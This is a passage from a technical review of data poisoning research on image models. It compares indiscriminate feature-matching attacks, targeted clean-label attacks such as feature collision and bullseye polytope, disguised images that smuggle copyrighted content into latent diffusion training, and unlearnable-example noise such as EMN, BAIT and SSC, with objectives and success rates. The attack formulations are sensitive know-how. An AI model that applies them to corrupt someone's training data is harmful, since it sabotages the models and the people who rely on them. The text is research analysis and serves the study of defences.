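This could happen often, because the target head misclassifies many clean images and the poison has to sit where it supports those mistakes, so the nearest photograph may well belong to another class. Lu and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, or what total gradient remained afterwards. An attacker could avoid the problem by searching only among photographs with the right label, but would then start further away. They could also run GC again from the newly chosen photographs with their own labels, but the reported runs don't include such a round.

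*SaTML Rebuttal* describes the damage from GC on features as an upper bound on the damage feature matching can do. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a strict bound, because the relabelled images no longer target the same solution, and an imperfect match can by chance do more damage than the original. In the transfer setting, one feature-matching run exceeds the bound by 0.38 points.

### Results in the same-dataset setting

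The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points and includes constrained GC on images and GC on features for comparison. The last column compares the size of the poisoned images' pixel values with the normal range.

| Attack | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC on images, with constraints | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 | Normal (clipped) |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.10 | 11.06 | 17.46 | Normal |
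| Feature matching, $\beta=0.25$ | 6.30 | 7.38 | 13.56 | 20.54 | About 1× |
| Feature matching, $\beta=0.1$ | 12.44 | 13.15 | 15.47 | 24.57 | About 3× |
| Feature matching, $\beta=0.05$ | 14.37 | 15.42 | 17.72 | 26.52 | About 5.5× |
| GC on features | 36.61 | 36.68 | 35.62 | 37.56 | No images |

(Two of the drops for $\beta=0.1$ don't agree with the accuracies printed beside them, which imply 12.47 at 3% and 16.47 at 50%.)

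Both staged attacks do more damage than constrained GC at every budget. With $\beta=0.25$, where the images stay in roughly the normal range and look unaltered, feature matching does 3.80 to 6.16 points more damage than constrained GC. At a 3% fraction, its effect is two and a half times that of constrained GC, but only 17% of the drop caused by inserting the poisoned features directly. At a 100% fraction, it reaches 55% of that drop.

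Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 roughly doubles the damage at 3%. Lowering it again to 0.05 adds less than two points. Lu and colleagues note that the added noise makes the images easy for people to pick out at either setting.

The pixel values are a bigger obstacle for an attacker who posts pictures online. *SaTML Rebuttal* reports that clean pixels run from about −2.43 to 2.75 after the usual rescaling. Three times the upper limit is roughly 540 on the ordinary 0–255 scale, and 5.5 times is about 890. Saving the picture as an image file would cut both values to 255, which would also change the features the attacker had worked to match. Only an attacker who can supply raw numbers can therefore achieve the drops of 12.44 and 14.37 points, and 6.30 is the fairer figure for a poisoned photograph.

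Part of the extra damage may come from larger pixel values. If the wanted features at 3% are four times the normal size, an attacker can approach them by making the whole image more extreme, and the images do become more extreme as $\beta$ falls. Lu and colleagues report no feature-matching run that combines a low $\beta$ with clipping at every step, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage would remain if the pixels had to stay in range.

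### Where the improvement comes from

Lu and colleagues attribute the staged attack's advantage over constrained GC to its stages, which they say make the constrained problem easier to optimise. But the two attacks also differ in several other ways.

Feature matching starts from photographs chosen for their features, while GC starts from random ones. Feature matching also doesn't use clipping, although that should matter little at $\beta=0.25$, and it puts less weight on closeness, since GC's penalty corresponds to $\beta=1$.

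Even with equal weights, the penalties wouldn't be equally strict, because each is weighed against a different quantity. In feature matching, the feature error and the closeness penalty are both computed per image, so their balance doesn't depend on the number of images. In GC, the gradient term is one number for the whole dataset. If GC's penalty is a sum over the poisoned images, which the paper leaves unclear, it grows relative to the gradient term as more images are poisoned. The images might then hardly change, and GC would do badly whether or not staging is a good idea. This explanation doesn't apply if the penalty is an average.

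At a 3% fraction, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.05 adds 8.07 points, more than twice the 3.80-point gap between feature matching and constrained GC. A moderate difference in how tightly the two attacks constrain their images could therefore account for the entire gap.

The decoder inversion results are some evidence that staging helps by itself. Decoder inversion uses the same poisoned features but keeps the original starting images and labels, and it still does 1.65 to 3.08 points more damage than constrained GC. However, it has no explicit penalty on distance from the clean images, so its images may differ more from them than GC's do.

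An ablation could separate these effects by changing one ingredient at a time. It would run feature matching from random starting images and direct GC from the nearest-feature ones, then compare the attacks at the same measured distance from the clean images. Lu and colleagues report no such test, and Lu's thesis lists none among its additional experiments. When a reviewer asked about the comparison, Lu and colleagues replied in *SaTML Rebuttal* that the perturbations are hard to compare directly, except by looking at the images and the damage. That seems too pessimistic, since both attacks start from known clean images and computing the average distance from them takes only a few lines of code.

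In the same replies, they concede that feature-targeted attacks are "only one solution" to the optimisation problem and that better methods might improve GC on images directly. The mathematics supports this, since any set of images that feature matching finds is also a candidate for direct GC under the same limits. A perfect direct search would therefore cancel at least as much of the gradient.

This also suggests calculating GC's penalised objective on the finished images and labels from feature matching, which requires no new attack. If the value is lower than the one at which constrained GC stopped, the direct search missed a better solution, and continuing GC from those images might improve the attack further. If the value is higher, feature matching does more damage either because it constrains the images less tightly or because GC's objective is a poor predictor of test accuracy.

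## Attacks that need to match only one real image

With images in roughly the normal pixel range, feature matching lowered accuracy by 6.30 points at a 3% poisoning fraction. Six years earlier, the attack it is based on had changed the intended prediction in all 1,099 attempts, using a single poisoned image each time. That attack was targeted, so it only had to make the head misclassify one chosen photograph, and it only had to match that photograph's features.

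### Feature collision

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a particular fish photograph $t$ as a dog. They can't alter $t$, which the victim will see only after training. In feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog (the base image) and runs the same search as in feature matching, with $f(t)$ as the wanted features.

The poisoned image still looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog", but the extractor gives it nearly the same features as the fish. A head trained on clean data would classify it as a fish. To fit the "dog" label, retraining has to move the decision boundary past the poison, and this often puts the fish on the dog side too. The fish is certain to end up there if the two feature vectors are closer together than the poison is to the new boundary.

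Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a frozen Inception-v3 network with 2,048 features. They trained a head on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison, and repeated this with each of the 1,099 test images as the target. Every attack succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255.

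They warn that this isn't generally possible. Their classifier head had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit the poison's label no matter how many fish had similar features. The CIFAR-10 head in the running example has 512 weights per class and 50,000 clean images. One poison adds only one of the 50,001 terms in the training loss, so the head can leave it misclassified with little increase in the total loss.

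### Surrounding the target

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found two problems with feature collision. First, each poison has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values, and optimising for this often adds traces of the target to the image. In one of their examples, almost a whole fish is visible in a picture of a hook. Second, images that collide in one network may not collide in another, so the attack tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's extractor.

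Their alternative, convex polytope, uses several poisons from the same class. It only asks that the target's features be a weighted average of theirs. If the poisons have features $z_1,\ldots,z_m$, the attacker wants

$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^m c_j z_j, \qquad c_j\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^m c_j=1 .$$

The set of all such averages is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, whose corners are among the poisons.

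A short proof shows why this is enough. Suppose the retrained head classifies every poison as a ship. For each poison $j$ and every other class $k$, the ship score is then higher:

$$(w_{\text{ship}}-w_k)\cdot z_j+(b_{\text{ship}}-b_k)>0 .$$

Multiply each of these inequalities by $c_j$ and add them up. The weights sum to 1, so the offsets come through unchanged:

$$(w_{\text{ship}}-w_k)\cdot f(t)+(b_{\text{ship}}-b_k)=\sum_{j=1}^m c_j\big[(w_{\text{ship}}-w_k)\cdot z_j+(b_{\text{ship}}-b_k)\big]>0 .$$

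The ship score is therefore also higher than every other class's score at the target. The proof holds however the victim trained the head. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

The guarantee holds only if the target is inside the polytope in the victim's own feature space and the head predicts "ship" for the poisons. The poisons' training labels alone don't ensure that prediction.

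Averaging also makes suitable poison images easier to find. With five poisons and 512 features, collision imposes 2,560 conditions, one for each feature of each poison, while averaging imposes only 512. One poison can offset another's error, and each can change mainly along the feature directions that are easiest to shift for that image.

For a victim with unknown weights, the attacker trains several substitute networks $f_i$ and minimises

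$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_j c_{ij} f_i(x_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2},$$

with a limit on how far each image may move from its clean original. Each network has its own weights $c_{ij}$. The algorithm finds the best weights for the current images, takes one gradient step on the images, clips them to the limit and repeats.

Zhu and colleagues tried this with extractors trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and heads trained on 500 others. To make the victim classify a chosen frog as a ship, they altered five ship photographs, 1% of the 500, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1 (about 25 out of 255, if values run from 0 to 1). They repeated the attack for 50 frogs on each of eight victim networks, using 18 substitutes. Feature collision succeeded no more than half the time on any network, while convex polytope reached or came close to half on most.

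### Centring the target

The convex polytope objective falls to zero as soon as the target is anywhere inside the polytope, so the target tends to end up near the edge. There, a small difference between the substitute network and the victim's can put it outside. The search is also slow. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured about 17 GPU-hours for five poisons, with about 15 of those hours spent finding the weights.

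Bullseye polytope fixes every weight at $1/m$, so the attacker minimises

$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\frac1m\sum_j f_i(x_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2}.$$

Fixing the weights at equal values removes the slow step, and the objective reaches zero only when the target is at the centre of the poisons. In the set-up that Zhu and colleagues used, this cut the time for 4,000 steps from 1,002 minutes to 47. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The more even sets generally worked better, which suggests that the gain comes partly from centring the target and not only from fixing the weights.

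The next table gives their success rates after 800 steps, averaged over eight victim networks whose weights the attacker didn't know.

| Poisoned images | Largest pixel change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 28.00% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 42.50% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 49.50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 57.75% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.50% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 33.00% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 40.43% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 39.75% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 43.25% |

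Adding poisons keeps helping the attack, but loosening the pixel limit beyond about 0.05 does not. With ten poisons, convex polytope succeeded 51.25% of the time and took 603 minutes, while bullseye polytope took seven minutes. The proof's conditions often failed in practice. For example, with five poisons and a pixel limit of 0.1, the victim models classified only 84.45% of the poisons as ships.

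Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all three attacks on the same benchmark, limiting pixel changes to 8/255. For CIFAR-10, the frozen extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes, and the head was trained on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The table below shows success rates over 100 trials, including an additional test by Aghakhani and colleagues on a ResNet-18 with unknown weights. TinyImageNet is a 200-class collection of somewhat larger images.

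| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, same architecture, unknown weights | TinyImageNet, known extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 10% | 100% |

The columns for known extractors are the right comparison for the indiscriminate attacks, because Lu and colleagues also give the attacker the extractor's weights. Without the weights, even the best attack here rarely succeeds. The 57.75% in the earlier table came from an easier test, in which the attacker had 18 substitutes trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When the substitutes and the victim shared no training images, success fell to between 20% and 25%.

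### Why a single target is easier

One possible reason for these results is that the features to be matched come from a real photograph, so at least one image can produce them. The vectors that GC computes might not be the features of any image. But the photograph looks nothing like the base image, so there may still be no acceptable poison with the same features.

The measurements suggest that an acceptable poison can often match the target closely enough. On Inception-v3, pixel changes of at most 2 out of 255 were enough. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Aghakhani and colleagues found that raising the pixel limit above 0.05 generally didn't improve the match. They traced most of the failures to clean images of the target's own class with features close to the target's, which led the head to classify the target correctly, and often some of the poisons too. Adding poisons didn't improve the match either,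 but they could outnumber the clean images around the target. So clean images near the target are the main obstacle once the pixel limit is moderately loose.

The other possible reason is that a targeted attack has to change only one prediction. GC aims to keep the entire head at specific parameters, while training on the clean data pulls the head away from them. A targeted attack succeeds with any head that misclassifies $t$, and a change confined to a small region of feature space barely affects the loss on the clean data.

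The indiscriminate attack looks less weak when measured by poisons per changed prediction. In the same-dataset setting, feature matching with 1,500 poisons and $\beta=0.25$ left the victim with 630 fewer correct predictions on the test set, or one for every 2.4 poisons. Bullseye polytope used 25 poisons per target in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. This comparison favours the indiscriminate attack because any changed prediction counts, including those the clean head only just got right. The training sets also differ in size by a factor of 20. Still, a targeted attack with an 85% success rate may reduce a classifier's accuracy less than an indiscriminate attack that seems to have failed.

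A single set of poisons can change several predictions if the targets are close together. Aghakhani and colleagues aimed five poisons at the average features of five photographs of the same car from different angles. The attack succeeded on 49.56% of unseen views of the car, over 16 percentage points more than when they aimed at one photograph. The average features were still attainable in principle, because the five photographs themselves produce them.

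An experimenter could separate the two reasons by running an indiscriminate attack whose target features must come from real photographs. If the finished images did much more damage than images made to match GC's freely chosen vectors, attainability would be a large part of the explanation. Features from real photographs might do less damage to begin with, so the experimenter would also have to insert them directly and compare the results. None of the papers on these three attacks includes such a test.

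### When the extractor also learns

Training only the head appears to make targeted attacks easier and indiscriminate ones harder.

In the first experiments on targeted attacks, Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison no longer worked when they retrained every layer of a small network, even though its features had overlapped with the target's before retraining. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poison's features back to those of its own class. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average when only that layer was retrained. To get a success rate of about 60%, they needed 50 poisons, each with a copy of the target blended in at 30% opacity. Zhu and colleagues had almost no success against end-to-end training when they built the polytope only in the last layer's features. Building one at several layers raised the success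 rate above 60% on architectures for which they had substitute networks.

For indiscriminate attacks, Lu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, although their comparison of constrained attacks leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

These findings are compatible. A network that keeps learning can separate two images that its earlier layers had given similar features, which undoes an attack based on a collision. An indiscriminate attack aims for general damage and doesn't need any particular collision to last, so it may still gain from continued learning.

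The finding for targeted attacks depends partly on the attack used, since all three were designed mainly for a frozen extractor. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests with networks trained from scratch, each succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching, which was designed for networks trained from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time. It alters images so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would make the network misclassify the target. Its average success rate is much higher in more recent tests.

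### Easy and hard targets

The success rates given so far are averages over many targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that such averages hide the targets on which attacks usually fail.

The first experiments used gradient matching to alter 1% of the training images for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They aimed to have each of the first 100 test images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack. The success rate averaged 78.94% but varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in every run, while 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of runs.

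To predict which targets would be hard, they trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training, a measure they call ergodic prediction accuracy. An image that the networks classify correctly early and consistently should be hard to poison. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest.

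Xu and colleagues tested a frozen extractor in a separate experiment. They used the benchmark's setup, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a linear head trained on 250 CIFAR-10 images per class. Here they based the score on the model's confidence in the correct class. They included only targets that every clean head classified correctly at the end of training, and altered 1% of the head's training images.

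| Attack on the frozen extractor | Hard targets | Easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The benchmark averages of 22% and 85% are much closer to the results for easy targets than to those for hard ones. On hard targets, feature collision almost never works, while bullseye polytope still works about half the time and so keeps some of its advantage.

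Attack success varies enormously between hard and easy targets in these results, even though every target is a real photograph and so has features that some image can produce. Attainable features are therefore not enough to explain why a targeted attack succeeds. How firmly the clean data support the right answer seems to matter more, although Xu and colleagues don't report how closely the poisons matched each target, so differences in matching could account for part of the gap.

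Altering more images doesn't fully make up for a hard target. In gradient matching attacks on models trained from scratch, raising the share of altered images from 1% to 5% increased success on ten hard targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%. On ten easy targets, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% of images altered.

The score is better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary targets. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope but −0.144 for gradient matching, where it accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The ranking failed on TinyImageNet, and in one test the targets ranked easiest were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few images per class to learn the classes properly.

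The score also does not depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. To account for this, Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance $\delta$. They calculate the gradient that would train the clean model to give the target $t$ the wrong label $q$. The distance is the size of the smallest single step along that gradient that changes the prediction to $q$. The calculation uses no poisoned images, so it takes about a second per target.

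For a linear head, the formula is simple. Let $y$ be the right class, with clean scores $s_y$ and $s_q$ and probabilities $p_y$ and $p_q$. A step of size $\eta$ raises the score of $q$ by $\eta(1-p_q)(\|f(t)\|_2^2+1)$ and lowers that of $y$ by $\eta p_y(\|f(t)\|_2^2+1)$. If $y$ is the last class that $q$ has to overtake, then

$$\delta=\frac{s_y-s_q}{(1-p_q+p_y)\,(\|f(t)\|_2^2+1)} .$$

A target's distance from being poisoned, $\delta$, is large when the clean head strongly prefers the right class and the target's features are small. Xu and colleagues tested $\delta$, along with an estimate of the necessary budget based on the reachability threshold, only on networks trained from scratch. For planes, the wrong class that worked least often (57%) had an average $\delta$ of 0.119, and the one that worked most often (74%) had 0.105. But the spread within each group was about 0.03 to 0.04, and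 for cats and horses the class that worked most often had the larger $\delta$, so $\delta$ is a rough guide to which wrong class is easiest to induce.

### Encoders built to reconstruct images

Feature matching can also work when the encoder is designed to preserve the picture. A latent diffusion model, a common type of image generator, compresses each training image with a fixed encoder $E$ and learns to generate the compressed versions, called latents. A decoder then turns the latents into pictures. Like a linear head, the generator is trained only on the encoder's outputs, so it can't distinguish two pictures with the same latent.

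Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, use this to hide one picture inside another. Given a copyrighted image $c$ and an innocent-looking base image $b$, they search for a disguise $x$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,D(b,x)+\|E(c)-E(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $D$ combines absolute pixel differences with structural similarity, and $\alpha$ sets how closely the disguise must resemble the base. All pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

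They used textual inversion to see what a model learns from the disguises. This technique takes a few pictures of something and finds a vector that represents it as a new "word" in the model's prompts, without changing the model's weights. They trained on three or four disguises at a time, with no copies of the copyrighted image. When prompted with the new word, the model produced Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, the style of *The Starry Night*, and a letter A that had been hidden in photographs of a water bottle.

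This works on an encoder designed for reconstruction because the encoder and decoder only need to do well on ordinary pictures. If the decoder rebuilt every possible image faithfully, two different pictures could never share a latent, but the search can look for unusual pictures on which the encoder and decoder fail. A disguised image whose latent closely matches the hidden picture's should therefore decode into something like the hidden picture, and Lu and colleagues propose using this to detect disguises. The attacker also has many pixel values to adjust for each latent number. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and outputs four channels, which leaves 48 pixel values per latent number, compared with 6 per feature for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

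The attacker's task is also easier here because the disguises are the whole training set for textual inversion and don't have to outweigh any clean data. It is easier still when the target latent is close to the base image's. In the water bottle test, the target was the base photograph with the letter added, so the disguise only had to hide the letter.

Xu and colleagues revisited this attack in 2026 and found that it also depends on the choice of images. Their target was a view of Tübingen in the style of *The Starry Night*, and their base was the same view in watercolour. As they blurred the base more heavily, the generated pictures lost the target's swirling style, and with a blur kernel larger than 10 the model learned nothing useful. This is probably because the disguise then has to look blurred while its latent contains sharp detail. The attack also failed to reproduce the style when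 they chose a target with a much simpler layout. They judged these results by eye from a handful of pictures and gave no success rates, so it isn't known how often disguises fail.

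## Perturbing every training image

When Lu and colleagues (2024) perturbed all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make them unlearnable and trained a head on a frozen extractor, accuracy fell by 7.55 points, only slightly more than the drop from adding 1,500 images made by feature matching. Unlearnable examples might be expected to do far more damage, because they don't have to compete with clean data.

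### Error-minimising noise

Lu and colleagues used error-minimising noise (EMN), the method with which Huang and colleagues introduced unlearnable examples. EMN replaces the attacker's nested problem with a simpler one. For a fixed extractor, it is

$$\min_{\omega}\;\min_{\delta\in\Gamma}\; l(f(\mu+\delta);\omega),$$

where $\delta$ is the noise on the training images and $\Gamma$ limits how far each pixel may change.

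Both minimisations lower the same training loss, so the attacker can alternate between them without needing an inverse Hessian or a target head. One step trains the model on the noisy images. The next adjusts the noise to lower the loss further and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

Noise that lowers the victim's training loss does harm because the loss can fall without the model using the picture itself. Once the noise makes the model confident in the right label, the image contributes almost no gradient, so the model learns little more from it. The model has learned a shortcut from noise to label, which doesn't work on clean test images because they don't contain the noise.

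Huang and colleagues found that the noise works whether each image has its own pattern or all images in a class share one. The noise can also be confined to a small patch. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) write in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that the most common explanation for such attacks is that the noise patterns are linearly separable, so a linear classifier could predict the labels from the noise alone.

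The EMN objective doesn't measure test accuracy, though. The damage is a side effect that depends on the model relying more on the noise than on the picture.

### Why the shortcut must already be visible

A frozen extractor can't learn to respond more strongly to the noise, so the head can use only what already shows up in the features. Patterns that are easy to separate in pixel space may lie mostly in directions the extractor responds to weakly, and so barely change the features.

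A small example with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, shows how visible the shortcut has to be. Each image has two independent, normally distributed features, each measured in units of its standard deviation within a class. The first feature is genuine and has mean $1.28y$, which gives 90% accuracy by itself. The second is unrelated to the class in clean images, but the noise adds $ry$ to it in every training image.

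With enough data, logistic regression gives the two features weights in the ratio $1.28:r$. On clean test images the second feature is back to random variation, so accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28^2}{\sqrt{1.28^2+r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Shift $r$ caused by the noise | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
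|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% |
| 20 | 100% | 53% |

A shortcut can make training accuracy perfect while the head still classifies clean images better than chance. To bring clean accuracy close to chance, the noise has to shift a feature by many times its ordinary variation. A trainable network can increase this ratio, $r$, by learning a feature that responds strongly to the noise and to little else. With a frozen extractor, the attacker has to get the whole shift from existing features.

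EMN can also lower the training loss without harming the classifier. For example, if the noise pushes the genuine feature of a frog image further in the frog direction, the loss falls but the head still classifies clean frogs correctly. Many such harmless changes are possible when the extractor has good class features, and the EMN objective doesn't penalise them.

### The three-way comparison

Lu and colleagues compared EMN under three kinds of training, using a separate noise pattern for each image. They adapted the noise to how the victim trains, rather than testing the frozen extractor with noise made for a different network.

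| Setting | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with EMN | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-dataset | From random weights | 94.77% | 19.93% | 74.84 |
| Same-dataset | Pre-trained, all layers trainable | 95.22% | 68.79% | 26.43 |
| Same-dataset | Pre-trained, extractor frozen | 89.71% | 82.16% | 7.55 |
| Transfer | From random weights | 94.42% | 18.89% | 75.53 |
| Transfer | Pre-trained, all layers trainable | 95.09% | 66.05% | 29.04 |
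| Transfer | Pre-trained, extractor frozen | 93.03% | 85.15% | 7.88 |

The figures for random weights come from Huang and colleagues' original paper and are for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Neither network was pre-trained, so "transfer" in the fourth row refers only to the larger network. Differences in training procedure could explain part of the gap between these rows and the others, but are very unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap is more than 45 points.

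Lu and colleagues ran the other rows themselves, which makes the comparison between trainable and frozen extractors more reliable. In the same-dataset setting, freezing the extractor lowers the victim's accuracy by 5.51 points on clean data but raises it by 13.37 points on noisy data. In the transfer setting, freezing lowers accuracy by 2.06 points on clean data and raises it by 19.10 points on noisy data.

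The same-dataset setting is odd for unlearnable examples because the extractor was already trained on clean versions of the images that the noise is meant to protect. But this can't be the main reason for the small drop, because the drop is almost the same in the transfer setting, where the extractor was trained on ImageNet instead.

Lu and colleagues suggest that adding a fixed encoder could be a natural defence against unlearnable examples. They tested only EMN, which was designed for networks that start from random weights.

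### Noise designed for pre-trained networks

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, examine the middle case, where the victim starts from pre-trained weights and trains every layer. Their main test uses a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255. EMN reduced accuracy from 84.10% to 61.82%. This drop of 22.28 points is close to the 26 to 29 points that Lu and colleagues found with other pre-trained networks.

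Li and colleagues then replaced the pre-trained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy on clean test images fell steadily. They also found that the weights of a randomly initialised network moved much less during training on EMN data than on clean data, whereas those of a pre-trained network moved about as far on both. The pre-trained network's test accuracy also rose as it trained. They conclude that the pre-trained features already connect an image's content to its label, so training can follow that connection instead of the noise.

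Training on several tasks at once may, like pre-training, protect this connection. Ye and colleagues trained networks on tasks including scene classification, depth estimation and segmentation, and found that existing types of noise did little harm, even to classification. They attribute this partly to conflicts between the tasks, since noise that lowers the loss for one task may not lower it for another.

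To overcome pre-training, Li and colleagues propose BAIT, which makes the noise compete with the content of the image. Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$, $\delta^j$ the noise for class $j$, and $F_\theta$ the whole network, including its head. BAIT solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\, l\big(F_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\, l\big(F_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,i\big),\qquad i\neq j .$$

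The network trains on frogs with frog noise, labelled "frog". The attacker then adjusts the truck noise so that the network classifies a frog carrying it as a truck. The image still shows a frog, so the noise has to be strong enough to override the image's content. In EMN, the noise never has to do this, because the noise and the content always match the same label.

This brings back a nested problem, which BAIT approximates by simulating one training step ahead. It starts with the wrong classes that the network scores highest, then uses random ones, and finishes with those scored lowest.

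The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five runs. It includes results for the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), which minimises the loss that remains after an adversary has altered the image again. The paper introduced this noise because adversarial training, in which a network learns from such altered images, can undo EMN.

| Noise on the training images | Network used to make the noise | Test accuracy |
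|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| EMN | Random starting weights | 61.82% |
| EMN | Pre-trained | 59.84% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Random starting weights | 74.46% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | Pre-trained | 56.08% |
| BAIT | Pre-trained | 14.40% |

EMN improves by only two points when its noise is made with a pre-trained network, so lacking the pre-trained weights doesn't explain its weakness. BAIT's advantage seems to come mainly from its objective. On CIFAR-100, BAIT noise made with a randomly initialised network still cut the pre-trained victim's accuracy from 55.73% to 22.83%, compared with 20.77% for noise made with a pre-trained network.

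BAIT's effect on accuracy depends on perturbing every image. When 10% of the images stayed clean, accuracy recovered to 71.88%. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 67.57%, so the perturbed 90% added only 4.31 points. An owner who wants to keep photographs from being useful for training could count that small gain as a success, but the classifier is still too accurate for an attacker who wants to make it useless.

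Li and colleagues froze one of the extractor's four main blocks of layers at a time, never the whole extractor. Freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy under several kinds of noise, though BAIT remained relatively effective. Freezing the third or fourth made the noise more harmful, perhaps because training then had to change the earlier layers more.

### Freezing part of the extractor

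*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied partial freezing in more detail, also with a ResNet-18 and a limit of 8/255. The next table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for EMN and for autoregressive noise, which is generated without a network.

| Frozen blocks | Clean data | EMN | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random starting weights | 93.40% | 18.47% | 13.91% |
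| Third and fourth | 93.42% | 43.15% | 12.41% |
| First | 95.21% | 55.48% | 33.61% |
| First and second | 90.54% | 64.93% | 79.27% |

Freezing the first two blocks restores most of the accuracy lost to autoregressive noise, while freezing the last two gives no protection. The table has no row for a pre-trained network with every layer trainable, so it doesn't separate the effect of freezing from that of pre-training.

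Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with the linear approximation used earlier for strong and weak directions. Pre-trained early layers respond mainly to the smooth, low-frequency structure of natural images, so they pass on little of the noise, which has relatively more energy at middle and high frequencies.

As evidence, they report a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the clean and noisy features in the early stages of a partly frozen network. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.98 still allows a change about a fifth as long as the feature vector, which could alter a prediction if it points in the right direction.

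Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), is meant to get the noise past these layers. It keeps the error-minimising objective but adds a penalty while training the network used to make the noise. The penalty compares that network's early features on noisy images with a frozen reference network's features on the clean originals. The comparison is based on which channels tend to activate together, so the noise should produce channel combinations that also occur in natural images.

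On a network with ImageNet weights and its first convolutional layer and first block frozen, SSC reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for EMN and 46.88% for the best of the seven competing methods. BAIT was not one of the seven, and the two papers' figures don't show whether SSC or BAIT is better, because Li and colleagues' main test trains every layer and their network is less accurate on clean data.

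Although SSC's noise is designed for frozen layers, it was less effective when those layers were better at recognising content. With ordinary pre-training on CIFAR-100, the victim's accuracy was 38.27%. This rose to 47.17% when pre-training also taught the early layers to classify images, and to 55.29% with the strongest version of that training.

Knowing the exact weights helps the attacker considerably. In one test, the victim trained only the last two blocks and the head. Noise made with the same pre-trained weights, and with the first convolutional layer and first block frozen, cut accuracy to 28.19%. Accuracy was 45% or higher on networks with different pre-trained weights. Wang and colleagues dismiss the known-weights case as unrealistic. That is fair for people who post photographs and don't know which network a scraper will use, but an attacker may well know which public extractor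 a particular victim has downloaded.

### Does the 2024 finding still hold?

The broader claim that a good starting point makes a network robust to unlearnable examples no longer holds. BAIT overcomes that robustness when every layer can train, and SSC does a lot of damage even when the earliest layers are frozen.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues test a fully frozen extractor, so the result for EMN still stands in that case. Both let later layers learn from the noise, so their success may not carry over to a linear head. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists BAIT as resistant to changes in the training pipeline, but this shouldn't be taken to cover training only the head.

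There is also reason to doubt that the robustness extends to every kind of noise. EMN is designed to leave the network with nothing to learn, whereas targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) makes it learn false associations. TAP alters each image so that a trained network classifies it as another class, but keeps the original label.

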